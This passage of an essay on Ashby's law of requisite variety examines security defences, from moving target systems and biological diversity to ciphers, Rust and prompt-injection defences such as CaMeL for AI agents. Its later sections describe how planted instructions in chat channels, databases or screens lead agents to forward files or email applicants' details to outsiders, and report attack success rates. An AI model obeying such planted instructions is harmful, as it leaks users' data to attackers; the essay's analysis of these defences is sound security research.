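Suppose the defender can switch among 64 configurations. If each exploit works against only one of them, an attacker needs 64 exploits to be sure of getting in. If each works against 16, four may be enough, and if one works against all 64, the attacker needs only that one. The arithmetic is the same as before, but now the defender wants k, here the number of configurations each exploit works against, to be small. Changes that leave exploits working, such as a new colour scheme, add variety but no protection, so the law supports changing a system only if the changes break exploits.

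Adams and colleagues' argument also depends on timing. In Ashby's game, R sees D's move before replying, and an attacker sees the system's configuration by scanning it. If the system changes before the attack to a configuration independent of the old one, the attacker's choice of exploit no longer depends on the configuration it faces. By the entropy version of the law, that choice then does nothing to lower the minimum entropy of the outcome. Even an attacker with all 64 exploits has to guess, with a one in 64 chance of being right.

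The reversal is not exact here, because occasional success is enough for many attackers. A thermostat that held the right temperature for one hour in 64 would be useless, but a thief who gets in on one attempt in 64 may be satisfied. If the system picks a configuration at random for each attempt, a single exploit tried 100 times has a 79% chance of working at least once. Adams and colleagues see this problem in a web service built from a pool of virtual servers with randomised software. The service had fairly few possible configurations, so an attacker could prepare an attack on one of them and wait for it to come up. A large network of hijacked computers would shorten the wait. The service also reset its servers after attacks, which would at least remove the intruder. The law therefore applies better to a spy who has to keep control of a mail server for a year than to a thief who needs to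 copy a database once.

After stating his law, Ashby notes that two regulators might compete, a case he says his chapters had not considered until then. His example is a predator and its prey, whose alternating threats and parries together decide the outcome. He refers the reader to game theory, whose pay-off table he identifies with his own table of outcomes. *Security is About Control* (Roque, Bush and Degni, 2016) later took up the idea of modelling attackers and defenders as interacting regulators, and argued that attacks succeed because people's models of a system are incomplete. It concluded that the science of security most resembles a military science. That comparison seems to fit the limits of Ashby's theorem, which can show that a player has too few moves but not how to play well with the moves available.

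### A moving shell around a fixed core

By 2013 engineers had built many moving target defences, which change things such as memory addresses, network settings or operating systems so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Adams and colleagues agree with the idea but think that most of these defences fall short, chiefly because they change the outside of a system and leave the inside alone. They cite a 2011 break-in at a well-known supplier of log-in tokens, devices that generate a new code for each log-in. The attackers went through parts of the company's internal systems that never changed, without defeating the changing codes, and the company spent millions on new tokens. Other defences change too rarely. Address randomisation, for example, rearranges a program's memory only when the program starts, so a program that runs for months keeps the same layout throughout.

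Their remedy is to make as many components as possible change, so that an attacker faces a system whose complexity grows exponentially. They cite the earlier string of ten numbers, in which each position has a variety of only four but the whole string has a variety of more than a million. But a large number of possible states does not by itself make a system exponentially harder to attack. Suppose a system has ten components, each with four possible versions, and an attacker can get in through any one component. An exploit for one version of the first component works against a quarter of all configurations, or 262,144. Four exploits, one for each version, therefore work against all 1,048,576. If the component never changed, one exploit would be enough. Changing the component therefore raises the minimum from one exploit to four, and the variety of the other nine components makes no difference.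 The criticism of fixed cores still holds, but the promise of exponential protection fails unless the attacker has to defeat a specific combination of components at once.

Adams and colleagues also object that designers of moving targets choose their timing arbitrarily, for instance by changing the system every 24 hours. They offer a formula in its place:

0 ≥ ΣH(D) − ΣH(R),

where H(D) is the entropy of the disturbances allowed into the system and H(R) that of the regulation. In this formula the defender is the regulator again. A system that reshuffles itself at random every hour has plenty of entropy, but the H(R|D) term in Ashby's full inequality cancels all of it. The benefit of reshuffling appears only when the attacker is treated as the regulator.

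The formula also doesn't give a timetable. Adams and colleagues say that disturbances from the internet have no upper bound. If so, no finite H(R) could satisfy the formula. They propose estimating the variety of all known interactions with the system and adding a safety margin for unknown channels, but someone would have to guess the margin, and they don't work out an interval for any real system.

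The product they end with also falls some way short of their ideal. L-3, which employed two of the five authors, sold a system that runs a web browser inside an isolated virtual machine and restores that machine from a clean copy whenever it detects something wrong. They describe the system as partly non-stationary, but each restoration brings back the same copy, including whatever flaw let the attacker in. It looks more like the kiosk with stronger isolation and a better reboot, which may be a good defence, though it would work by buffering.

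### Complexity without a count

Other writers have made the same substitution openly. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) credits the complexity researcher Yaneer Bar-Yam with noticing that variety can be seen as a synonym for complexity. It restates Ashby's theorem as a "law of requisite complexity", under which an efficient controller must be at least as complex as what it controls. Ashby did not prove this, and his k shows why it can't be true in general.

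Using the word can be harmless if the writer still counts the system's states. Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, treat the two terms as interchangeable but calculate a system's variety by multiplying the numbers of states its parts can take. They add that this product is a maximum, which a system reaches only if its parts vary independently. Parts that have to work together have less freedom, as muscle fibres do when they move a limb. Likewise, if a web server program runs on only two of four operating systems, a defender who multiplies the options will count configurations that don't exist.

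Norman and Bar-Yam also distinguish variety from scale. They write that the immune system cannot catch a baseball, and the muscles and nerves cannot eliminate a bacterium. Chin and colleagues' use of "variety" tends to blur this distinction.

In *Cyber C2*, written for Australia's defence research organisation, Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) say that a commander can reach requisite variety in two ways. One is to amplify the organisation's own variety with better models and tools. The other is to attenuate the environment's variety, as training does when it turns a crowd of individuals into soldiers whom one person can direct. A force with more variety than its adversary, which they call "variety overmatch", becomes hard for the adversary to understand and can surprise it. This is close to Adams and colleagues' case for keeping attackers guessing. But Salmond and colleagues acknowledge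 in a footnote that their notion of variety is qualitative where Ashby's is quantitative, so nobody could check from their account whether one side had overmatched the other. They also note that defensive teams already seldom find a network in the configuration it is supposed to have, and that the teams' own small changes can knock out critical services. Supporters of constant change need to take these problems into account.

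*Survival through transformation towards adaptive security* (Korobeynikov, 2026) draws on cybernetics even more loosely, to argue that organisations should spend less on strengthening walls and more on their capacity to transform themselves. The advice may be sound, but it involves no count of disturbances or responses, so the theorem can neither support nor contradict it.

### Diversity in living things

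Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, a group of biologists and computer scientists, reached a similar view of diversity without using Ashby. Their paper *Challenges in cybersecurity* (2021) compares the defences of organisms with those of computers and finds the two most alike in using diversity to be unpredictable. Attackers can use diversity in the same way. The parasite *Trypanosoma brucei* has one of many possible protein coats and changes it once the host's immune system can recognise it.

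A cuckoo is in a similar position to a hacker who has to attack a changing system. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, which raise the chicks because the eggs look like their own. Songbird species responded by evolving distinctive egg patterns, the cuckoos evolved to copy them, and in some songbird species each female now seems to lay eggs with her own markings. A cuckoo would have to match the eggs in a nest she has not yet seen, which in Ashby's terms means choosing her response before she knows the disturbance.

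Schrom and colleagues find such diversity at several levels in nature. A single body produces immune cells with many different receptors. People also differ in the genes that determine which fragments of a parasite their immune systems can recognise, so a parasite that goes undetected in one person may be detected in another. Computing has address randomisation, radios that hop between frequencies, and encryption keys used only once, but nearly all the world's computers run on a few operating systems and chip designs. Schrom and colleagues conclude that organisms use diversity more widely and at more levels than computing does, and they expect computer security to follow.

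Their comparison rests on examples rather than a measured count of levels, and some of their other observations weaken the lesson. They note that extra layers of defence use resources and can interfere with each other, as when skin delays immune cells' detection of an invader. They also note that natural selection can produce elaborate, many-layered defences that do no better in the long run than simple ones. So if organisms have more of something, that is only weak evidence that computers need it.

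Diversity between individuals also protects the population more than it protects any one member. A parasite suited to one person's genes can still kill that person, even if it spreads no further. Likewise, if each hospital ran different software, one exploit could not shut them all down, but the hospital it worked against would be no safer.

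## The view that the law is no general rule for design

People who want to match the attackers' variety and people who want to reduce it both use Ashby's law as a guide to building defences. Critics mostly accept the law's proof but object to what designers infer from it, and they consider the law a poor guide, at least as a general rule.

### What a theorem can do for a designer

Dewhurst calls the law a limited tautology and complains that people mistake it for a fact about the world. Dewhurst argues that they then ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when they design a controller. Since nothing can contradict a tautology, these phenomena must contradict only the popular reading of the law. Dewhurst still accepts the law as one strategy among others that may suit certain control situations.

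*Ashby's law of requisite variety* (Berrisford, 2019), a chapter for designers of business systems, lists some options they might miss. A controller that can't keep up may need faster or more reliable information, a tighter connection to whatever it controls, or the removal of a rival controller. Splitting the target into parts that mostly run themselves may also help. A security team that thinks only of adding responses could overlook a simple fix, such as ending other departments' right to change the firewall.

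Ashby would have agreed with much of this. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", and that experiments can only supply the tables to which it applies. He thought it too obvious to be worth stating in simple cases, such as the photographer with twenty subjects. He expected it to be useful for systems too large for intuition, such as a dictatorship, but added that the future would have to test his claim about Hitler's one man-power. Future events could not test the theorem itself, but they could test whether its conditions fit a dictatorship, where a single decree may have the same effect on millions of different people.

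A statement that is true by arithmetic can still rule designs out. Suppose a mail server attaches one of 16 labels to each message, and a second machine, which sees only the label, has to handle 20 kinds of message in 20 different ways. We can know before building the second machine that it will mishandle at least four kinds. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* describes the law as a very simple theorem with "truly profound consequences", and this example shows how it can be both. But the proof assumes that the 20 kinds need 20 different treatments, which someone has to establish by looking at the messages. If two treatments would do, 16 labels are more than enough.

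### Saving the strong form by counting differently

Heylighen and Joslyn, on Principia Cybernetica Web, reject the strong form of the law because it leaves out buffering. The best way to rescue the strong form is to change how one counts disturbances. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, states the law so that two disturbances count as one if the same response can counter both. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, likewise include in the environment only states that require distinct behaviour from the system.

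Under this rule the strong form is simply true. Let X be the state of the system and Y the state of the environment, counted in this way. An effective system never gives the same response to two different states of Y, so anyone who knows X also knows Y, and H(Y|X) = 0. Since the uncertainty about Y can't exceed the joint uncertainty about X and Y,

H(Y) ≤ H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(X).

The system therefore has at least as much variety as its environment. If one measure stops a thousand attacks, they now count as a single attack and need only one response, as in Ashby's version with buffering.

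However, to count this way, a designer must already know which responses stop which attacks, and that is most of what the designer wanted to find out. Ryan concedes in a footnote that this way of counting "does a lot of the work" and is the key assumption that real applications must satisfy.

The rule can also give more than one answer. Suppose one measure stops attacks 1 and 2, another stops 2 and 3, and another stops 3 and 4. A designer who groups 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 counts two attacks. One who starts by grouping 2 with 3 counts three, because no single measure stops both 1 and 4. The defender needs only two measures. To find that number, a designer has to search the table for the smallest set of measures that covers every attack, and the law does not show how to do this.

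Even without buffering, Heylighen and Joslyn's advice always to maximise internal variety would not follow from the law. The law sets a minimum, so a designer who needs at least ten responses has no reason yet to want a thousand. The advice has some support if disturbances are unlimited, because each extra bit of response variety could then further reduce the lowest possible variety of outcomes. But the regulator may be unable to achieve that lower limit.

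Others who take the law seriously conclude instead that a controller should be only as complex as it needs to be. Berrisford's ideal is a "lean controller" that knows as little as it can about what it controls. His example is a government that records every citizen as rich or poor and as communist or capitalist, but acts only when someone becomes a rich communist. It records four states but needs to distinguish only two. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) predicts that natural selection will produce organisms whose complexity matches that of their environment, rather than organisms that are as complex as possible. Ashby himself came to value economy. He and Roger Conant published a further theorem about regulators in 1970, and according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, they counted a regulator as good only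 if it was also not unnecessarily complex.

### Who decides which attacks are different

*Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* illustrates the strong form with a robot that handles four kinds of screw. If its owner adds two more kinds, the robot needs enough variety for six situations, unless the new screws differ from the old ones only in colour. In that case, the robot can turn them exactly as before. The number of situations depends on which differences matter to the job.

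The number of attacks also depends on how they are counted. A thousand rewordings of one trick may count as a thousand attacks or as one, so a defence that has too little variety when each rewording is counted separately may have plenty when they are grouped together. A vendor that sells detection rules in large numbers has a financial reason to count them separately.

This objection is strong against anyone who infers from a number of attacks how many defences a company needs, but weaker against the theorem. Ashby wrote that nobody studies all the facts, only those that bear on an interest already given, and he never claimed that variety was a property of the thing itself. In Berrisford's example, one manager of a lake wants to keep the water level steady and another wants to keep several species in balance, so they need different amounts of variety. Once someone has settled which outcomes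 are acceptable and which responses are available, the smallest number of responses that will do is a matter of fact.

Drawing distinctions too coarsely is as bad as drawing them too finely. If a hospital lists "ransomware" as one attack and "restore from backup" as its one response, it has as many responses as attacks and seems to satisfy the law. But some ransomware gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them, and restoring from backup doesn't prevent publication.

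### Variety at the right scale

Counting variety also requires choosing a level of detail, or scale. The 2014 paper on multiscale structure notes that Ashby's law does not distinguish large impacts from small ones. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of two people who can each move many kinds of small objects but can't work together. Between them they have a great many behaviours, but they can't move a couch.

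Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam deal with this by dividing the system into parts. Each part x is paired with y, the conditions in the environment that require distinct behaviour from that part, and H(y|x) must be zero for every pair. If two rooms need heat at different times, their thermostats must be able to act independently. If the rooms always need heat at the same time, the thermostats must switch together. Similarly, one national policy can't suit every town's schools, and towns setting their own policies can't manage the country's foreign trade.

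To compare a system with its environment, they give each a complexity profile, C(n), which is the amount of information it has at scale n. They then construct a family of profiles for which they can prove a multi-scale law of requisite variety. An effective system must satisfy

C(system, n) ≥ C(environment, n)

at every scale n, where Ashby's law compares only the totals.

Suppose, for example, that two guards each watch one gate and have no radio. Each knows eight procedures, which is three bits of variety, so together they have six. The only danger is a raid during which both gates must shut at once, so the environment has one bit of variety. By Ashby's count the guards have far more than they need. But that one bit involves both gates, so it also appears at scale two, where guards who act independently have no variety. Teaching each guard a ninth procedure would not fix this, but a radio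 would, because it would let them coordinate.

In this theory, coordinating by radio gives the guards more large-scale variety but less small-scale variety. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam require profiles to obey a sum rule, under which the complexities at all scales add up to the sum of the parts' separate entropies. The guards have six bits at scale one and none at scale two if they act independently, and three bits at each scale if they always do the same thing. A system with a given set of parts therefore can't have the most of both kinds of variety. NECSI, the institute where Bar-Yam works, describes complexity as a resource to distribute across scales instead of a quantity to maximise. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam chose the sum rule as a condition and say that others could replace it, so the exact trade-off depends on their definition, although some trade-off seems unavoidable.

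Scale matters for AI systems too. Zhuo and colleagues describe attacks in which each step looks innocent. A longer list of forbidden messages doesn't stop these attacks, because the harmful task differs from a harmless one only across the whole sequence of steps.

The multi-scale law is a stricter test than Ashby's, but it too can only rule designs out. A system's profile depends on how one divides the system into parts, and no single division is correct. An effective system must pass under every division, provided its environment is divided in the same way, so one failed comparison is enough to reject a design. However many comparisons a design passes, its responses may still be the wrong ones. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam say that measures of this kind can prove incompatibility but never a match.

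### Rows that nobody has written down

All of this assumes that the designer has a table to examine. A security team has to draw up its own, and attackers look for whatever the table leaves out. Roque and colleagues trace successful attacks to incomplete models. Their case study is abstraction, the practice of working with a simplified description of a component and ignoring how it works inside.

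A classic flaw of this kind is the buffer overflow. A programmer thinks of a stretch of memory as a box that holds a user's name, but more memory follows directly after it. If the program doesn't check the name's length, a long enough name will overwrite what follows, possibly including data that determines which instruction runs next. The programmer's table has no row for this case, in which a name is also a program.

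A story Ashby himself tells to explain communication shows the difficulty. A prisoner's wife wants to let him know whether an accomplice has been caught, and asks to send him a cup of coffee. The warder suspects a code. He adds a lot of sugar, in case sweetness is the signal, and takes away the spoon, in case the spoon is. Each step reduces several possibilities to one and so closes a channel. But the warder can close only the channels he thinks of, and the couple may have agreed on one he overlooks, such as the direction of the cup's handle.

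*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) mathematically models defenders who keep finding and repairing weaknesses. If the set of possible attacks is finite, then under certain conditions the defender will almost surely cover all of them eventually, and the paper bounds how long this takes. If the set is infinite, the defender can still cover any particular attack eventually, but at every moment some attack remains uncovered. For example, a defender who works through an endless numbered list at one attack a day will deal with attack 500 on day 500 but will never finish the list. It is uncertain which case applies to AI systems, but the paper notes that a system's capabilities can themselves introduce new ways to attack it.

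An incomplete table still has some use. If a defender knows of 30 attacks that each need a different response, the defence needs at least 30 responses, and undiscovered attacks can only raise that minimum. A defender with partial knowledge can therefore use the law to show that a defence has too few responses, but not that it has enough, because the next attack added to the table might need a response that nobody has prepared.

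Ryan quotes a more general lesson from the systems theorist Werner Ulrich. Ulrich's teacher, C. West Churchman, had asked how anyone could improve a large system without understanding all of it. Ulrich answered that people don't have to be omniscient to be rational, but must "learn to deal critically with the fact that we never are". For a security team, this favours measures that don't depend on a full list of possible attacks. For example, a backup that nobody can reach over the network is useful after many attacks that no one predicted.

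### Knowledge and cost

Having enough responses also doesn't help a defender who doesn't know which one to choose. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, Heylighen and Joslyn make this a separate law. A thermostat has to connect "too cold" with "heat", and a regulator without such knowledge has to try actions blindly. Suppose exactly one of a defender's 100 responses works against the current attack. A blind choice succeeds one time in 100. Adding another 100 responses that don't work against this attack reduces that to one time in 200. Heylighen and Joslyn recognise that more variety makes selection harder, yet they advise maximising it.

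They measure ignorance by H(R|D) and credit Aulin with adding this term to the law, but Ashby's entropy version already had it, so their objection applies to the slogan rather than the law. It is easy to misread the law as saying that enough variety guarantees control. Ryan, for example, prints it with the inequality reversed, as V(O) ≤ V(D) − V(R), and concludes that a regulator with more variety than the disturbances counters them perfectly. Ashby proved only that variety is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

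A regulator can also hold the wrong outcome steady. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 350°F (177°C). Berrisford adds that a controller needs a tight connection to its target and exclusive control over the variables it regulates. Designers can often arrange this inside a machine, but seldom in an organisation. For example, a company may regulate its laptops carefully, but its employees and software suppliers change them too.

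The law also doesn't account for the drawbacks of adding variety. In Ashby's game, an extra column can never hurt R, who is free not to use it, but a real response can do harm even when nobody needs it. For example, if each of 20 security products has an independent 2% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker in, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them does.

Filters on AI systems have drawbacks. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that filters miss some attacks and block some harmless material, and that output filters take more time and computing power than input filters because they must wait for the model's output and process more data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise warns of filters that allow harm and filters that unduly restrict legitimate use. Computation and wrongful blocks add up as more filters are used.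 If each of ten filters wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, independently of the others, together they block 9.6%.

It would be unreasonable to expect a theorem about a table of attacks and responses to account for the drawbacks of each defence, and a designer can assess those separately. By Ashby's formula, doubling the number of responses lowers the minimum variety of outcomes by as much as doubling the number of attacks each response stops. If the first would block another 5% of customers and the second would take an engineer a week, the designer can choose by comparing those drawbacks.

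## Whether one fixed defence can stop an open-ended range of attacks

Ashby's theorem can't settle whether a fixed defence will keep stopping new attacks from inventive attackers, because it sets no limit on k, the number of attacks that one response stops. Cryptography, programming languages and AI agents all offer examples of defences that stay the same while attacks change, and these examples show how large k can get in practice.

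### Short keys for long messages

Shannon proved a theorem about encryption that looks very like Ashby's law. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) he asked what a cipher needs for perfect secrecy, which means that an eavesdropper who reads the encrypted text learns nothing about the message, however much computing power they have. Write M for the message, C for the encrypted text and S for the secret key. Anyone who has both C and S can work out M, so an eavesdropper who has only C can't be more uncertain about the message than about the key:

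H(M|C) ≤ H(S|C) ≤ H(S).

The encrypted text gives away H(M) − H(M|C) bits about the message. Therefore

leak ≥ H(M) − H(S).

This has the same form as Ashby's bound, with the message in place of the disturbance, the key in place of the response and the leak in place of the outcome. The leak can be zero only if the key has at least as much entropy as the message. Two messages encrypted with the same key must also produce different texts so that the receiver can tell them apart, which corresponds to Ashby's ban on repeats within a column. The parallel is only in the arithmetic, because Ashby's regulator fits its response to the disturbance, while a sender picks the key at random.

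The one-time pad achieves perfect secrecy by using a random key as long as the message, so a four-gigabyte film needs 32 billion bits of key. The sender has to deliver the key in secret and use it only once, which is impractical for almost everyone. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher, can encrypt the same film with a 128-bit key.

By Shannon's inequality, the encrypted film then leaks all but 128 bits of its information. It narrows the possibilities to at most one film for each key, and probably only one of those would be watchable. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all, so nobody can get at the leaked information.

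A short key is therefore enough if the only attackers who matter have limited computing power. Against them k is enormous, because the same encryption stops every method that would take too long, including methods nobody has invented. Legitimate users only have to share a key and keep it safe, though they lose their data if they lose the key. But the defence works only if there is no fast way to break the cipher, and nobody has proved that for any cipher with a short key. People trust AES mainly because decades of attempts to break it have failed.

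In 2026 AI models began to find faster attacks on cryptographic schemes. One such scheme, HAWK, produces digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. Its security depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from one researcher, for about $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key of the smallest size from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that such an attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys.

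Nobody had deployed HAWK, and attacking its larger keys is still impractical. Its designers could restore the intended security by doubling the key size, but the scheme would then lose much of its appeal.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to those standards, but now plan to do so by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other companies had backed the US government's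 call for everyone to make the same move.

The statement adds that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The value of k for the affected algorithms was therefore never as large as people believed, and for years they had no sign of this. A missing entry in a virus scanner's list does less damage, because it lets only one virus through. If the assumption behind a cipher fails, everything that depends on the cipher is at risk at once, including messages recorded years ago, and the owners of millions of systems have to replace it.

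This is an argument for some variety, since defenders who already have a second standard based on different mathematics can switch to it if the first is broken. But they need only a few such standards, however many attacks there are. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought AI had become good at breaking ciphers at a convenient time, because the world was already changing its algorithms. He made an exception for the case in which AI undermines all of cryptography's hard problems, where no choice of standard would help.

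Even a sound cipher protects a message only while the message is encrypted. Someone who takes over the recipient's phone can read the message there, and programmers can make mistakes in the encryption software. Before the attack on HAWK, Claude Mythos Preview had found such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries.

### Ruling out a class of programming errors

A buffer overflow, in which a name that is too long overwrites whatever comes next in memory, is one kind of memory-safety flaw. In another kind, a program gives back a piece of memory but later uses it again, after a different part of the program has put something else there. An attacker who finds such a flaw can sometimes choose what code the program runs. The languages C and C++ leave it to programmers to avoid these errors, and even careful programmers make some.

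Rust, a newer language that gives programmers similar control over the machine, applies general checks instead. Each piece of data has one owner. The compiler, which turns the programmer's text into instructions a machine can run, rejects a program that might use data after its owner has released it. If a running program tries to write past the end of a list, it stops before overwriting anything. Stopping is usually an acceptable outcome in Ashby's sense, but not for a program that runs a pacemaker.

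None of these checks depends on what the attacker is trying to do. There may be thousands of ways to exploit an overflow, some still undiscovered, but they all need an overflow. Google describes Rust as eliminating "entire classes" of memory-safety vulnerabilities "by design", and has used it widely enough in Android to provide some evidence.

Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time. Google's chart puts the usual figure for the industry at 70%, and Android was above that in 2019. The data cover Google's own code and third-party open-source code, in five languages. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 a few years later (The Hacker News, 2025), so the drop in share wasn't just due to an increase in other flaws. Google achieved this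 mainly by writing new code in safer languages, while leaving much of the old code unchanged.

Google has found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million lines. The Rust rate is uncertain because it rests on a single flaw. If such flaws turn up at random, finding one is compatible with an expected number as high as five or six, or about 1.1 per million lines. People have also had longer to search the C and C++ code, and Google did not choose at random which components to write in Rust. Even so, these factors seem unlikely to explain a difference of several hundredfold.

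Rust's checks place almost no burden on phone owners, and developers may even benefit from them. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size made by Google's Android developers, many of whom work in both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review, and developers undid medium and large ones only about a quarter as often. Part of the difference may come from which developers choose Rust and what they use it for. Developers also have to learn the language, and a great deal of C++ will remain in use for years.

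The rule has an exception because some Rust code must deal directly with hardware or older software. Programmers can mark such code as "unsafe", which lifts some of the checks, and about 4% of Android's Rust is marked this way. The one flaw was in unsafe code in a library that handles images, and Google caught it before any public release. The flaw would have been useless to attackers anyway, because Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with areas that no program may touch, so overflowing such a block causes a crash.

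These checks don't catch most other errors. If a programmer forgets to check who is asking for a medical record, the program will give it to the wrong person whether it is written in Rust or C++. Android still needs many fixes. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports that the most serious flaw patched that month let an attacker run code remotely without the user doing anything.

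### Keeping untrusted text out of an agent's plan

AI agents have a problem much like the buffer overflow. An agent that reads email may take a sentence in a message as an instruction and act on it. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting instructions in whatever the agent will read. These instructions can be worded in endless ways, and filters trained to recognise them can miss a new wording, so some researchers have looked for a defence that doesn't depend on the wording.

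The best-known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the simple task of finding Bob's email address in a chat channel and sending him the time of a meeting. CaMeL divides the work as follows.

1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but nothing from the channel. It writes a plan in the form of a short program, which reads the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends him the time.
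2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from the messages, the interpreter gives them to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model returns a value of the kind the plan calls for, here an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees it.
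5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code looks at the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose someone posts an instruction in the channel for the agent to forward all the user's files. The plan was complete before any software opened the channel, so the message can't add a step to it, whatever its wording. It might still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which only the policies can catch.

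Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in email, chat, banking and travel, and 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve through planted instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on this benchmark than earlier defences, such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much larger drop. In its test of an adapted version of CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The adaptation may have kept CaMeL from completing some tasks, so 29 is probably a low estimate.

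Tasks fail mostly because the agent has to plan before it has seen any data, which is also why attacks fail. An ordinary agent told to do whatever a client's email asks can usually read the email and do it. CaMeL can't, because the necessary steps appear only in untrusted text, and it treats a client's instructions exactly like an attacker's. Peters-Gill and colleagues also saw plans go wrong without any attack. When one agent couldn't find data for the dates requested, it sometimes returned data for other dates, and the plan had no step for checking the dates.

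Attackers can also do some harm under CaMeL without changing the plan. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that attacks using planted false data succeeded 25% of the time against CaMeL without policies, 23.1% with ordinary policies and never with strict ones. However, strict policies are hard to write completely for real systems.

Several designs from 2026 extend CaMeL or enforce similar limits. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it has no natural way to enforce a rule about the whole job, such as that every security incident must be either resolved or referred to specialists. Nikolaou and colleagues instead check the plan before it runs. Their system translates the plan into a finite set of states and searches every path through them for violations. It reports any violation to the privileged model, which can then repair the plan. Because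 the translation simplifies loops, the system also rejects some safe plans. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a design in which an operating-system kernel limits which tools an agent can call. This limit is meant to hold even if an attacker has full control of the agent.

CaMeL's guarantee for one agent doesn't automatically extend to several working together, because an agent treats a request from another agent as if it came from a trusted user. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database. The instruction had no effect on the first two agents, but its text became part of the request to the third, which emailed job applicants' details to an outsider.

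Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested it with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, making 949 attempts per model with each defence. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. These attacks were not very demanding, however. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show it would resist stronger ones.

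On another benchmark, made up of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. The loss may therefore keep shrinking as models get better at planning ahead.

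Planning ahead is hardest for an agent that uses a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with a branch for each situation it could foresee. The quarantined model then reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter uses that report to choose a branch. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo, and about half of it went unused in any given run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

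The rule against taking instructions from the screen is fixed and works however an attack is worded, but the agent's plan now needs a suitable branch for everything that might legitimately appear there. The defence has largely moved the variety that Ashby's law requires into the agent's ordinary work, where a missing branch means a failed task instead of a stolen file. That is a good exchange for most users, though they will notice the failed tasks.

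An attacker can also use the plan's branches. If the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like one may get the agent to click on it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. CaMeL's policies are of little help, because a policy can sensibly restrict "send email" but not "click at this point", whose effect depends on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against false data in such agents to be probabilistic.

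### What a fixed defence has to assume

A cipher, Rust's checks and CaMeL's interpreter each enforce a property that engineers could state without listing attacks, so they also stop attacks that nobody has listed. But they don't stop attacks that leave the property intact, and a large k doesn't show how many of those there are. If attacks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, a rule that stops all the even ones has an infinite k but still misses infinitely many attacks. Ashby's formula can't measure what gets through, because V(D) and log₂ k are then both infinite and their difference is undefined. To judge the defence, someone has to examine which harms the property rules out.

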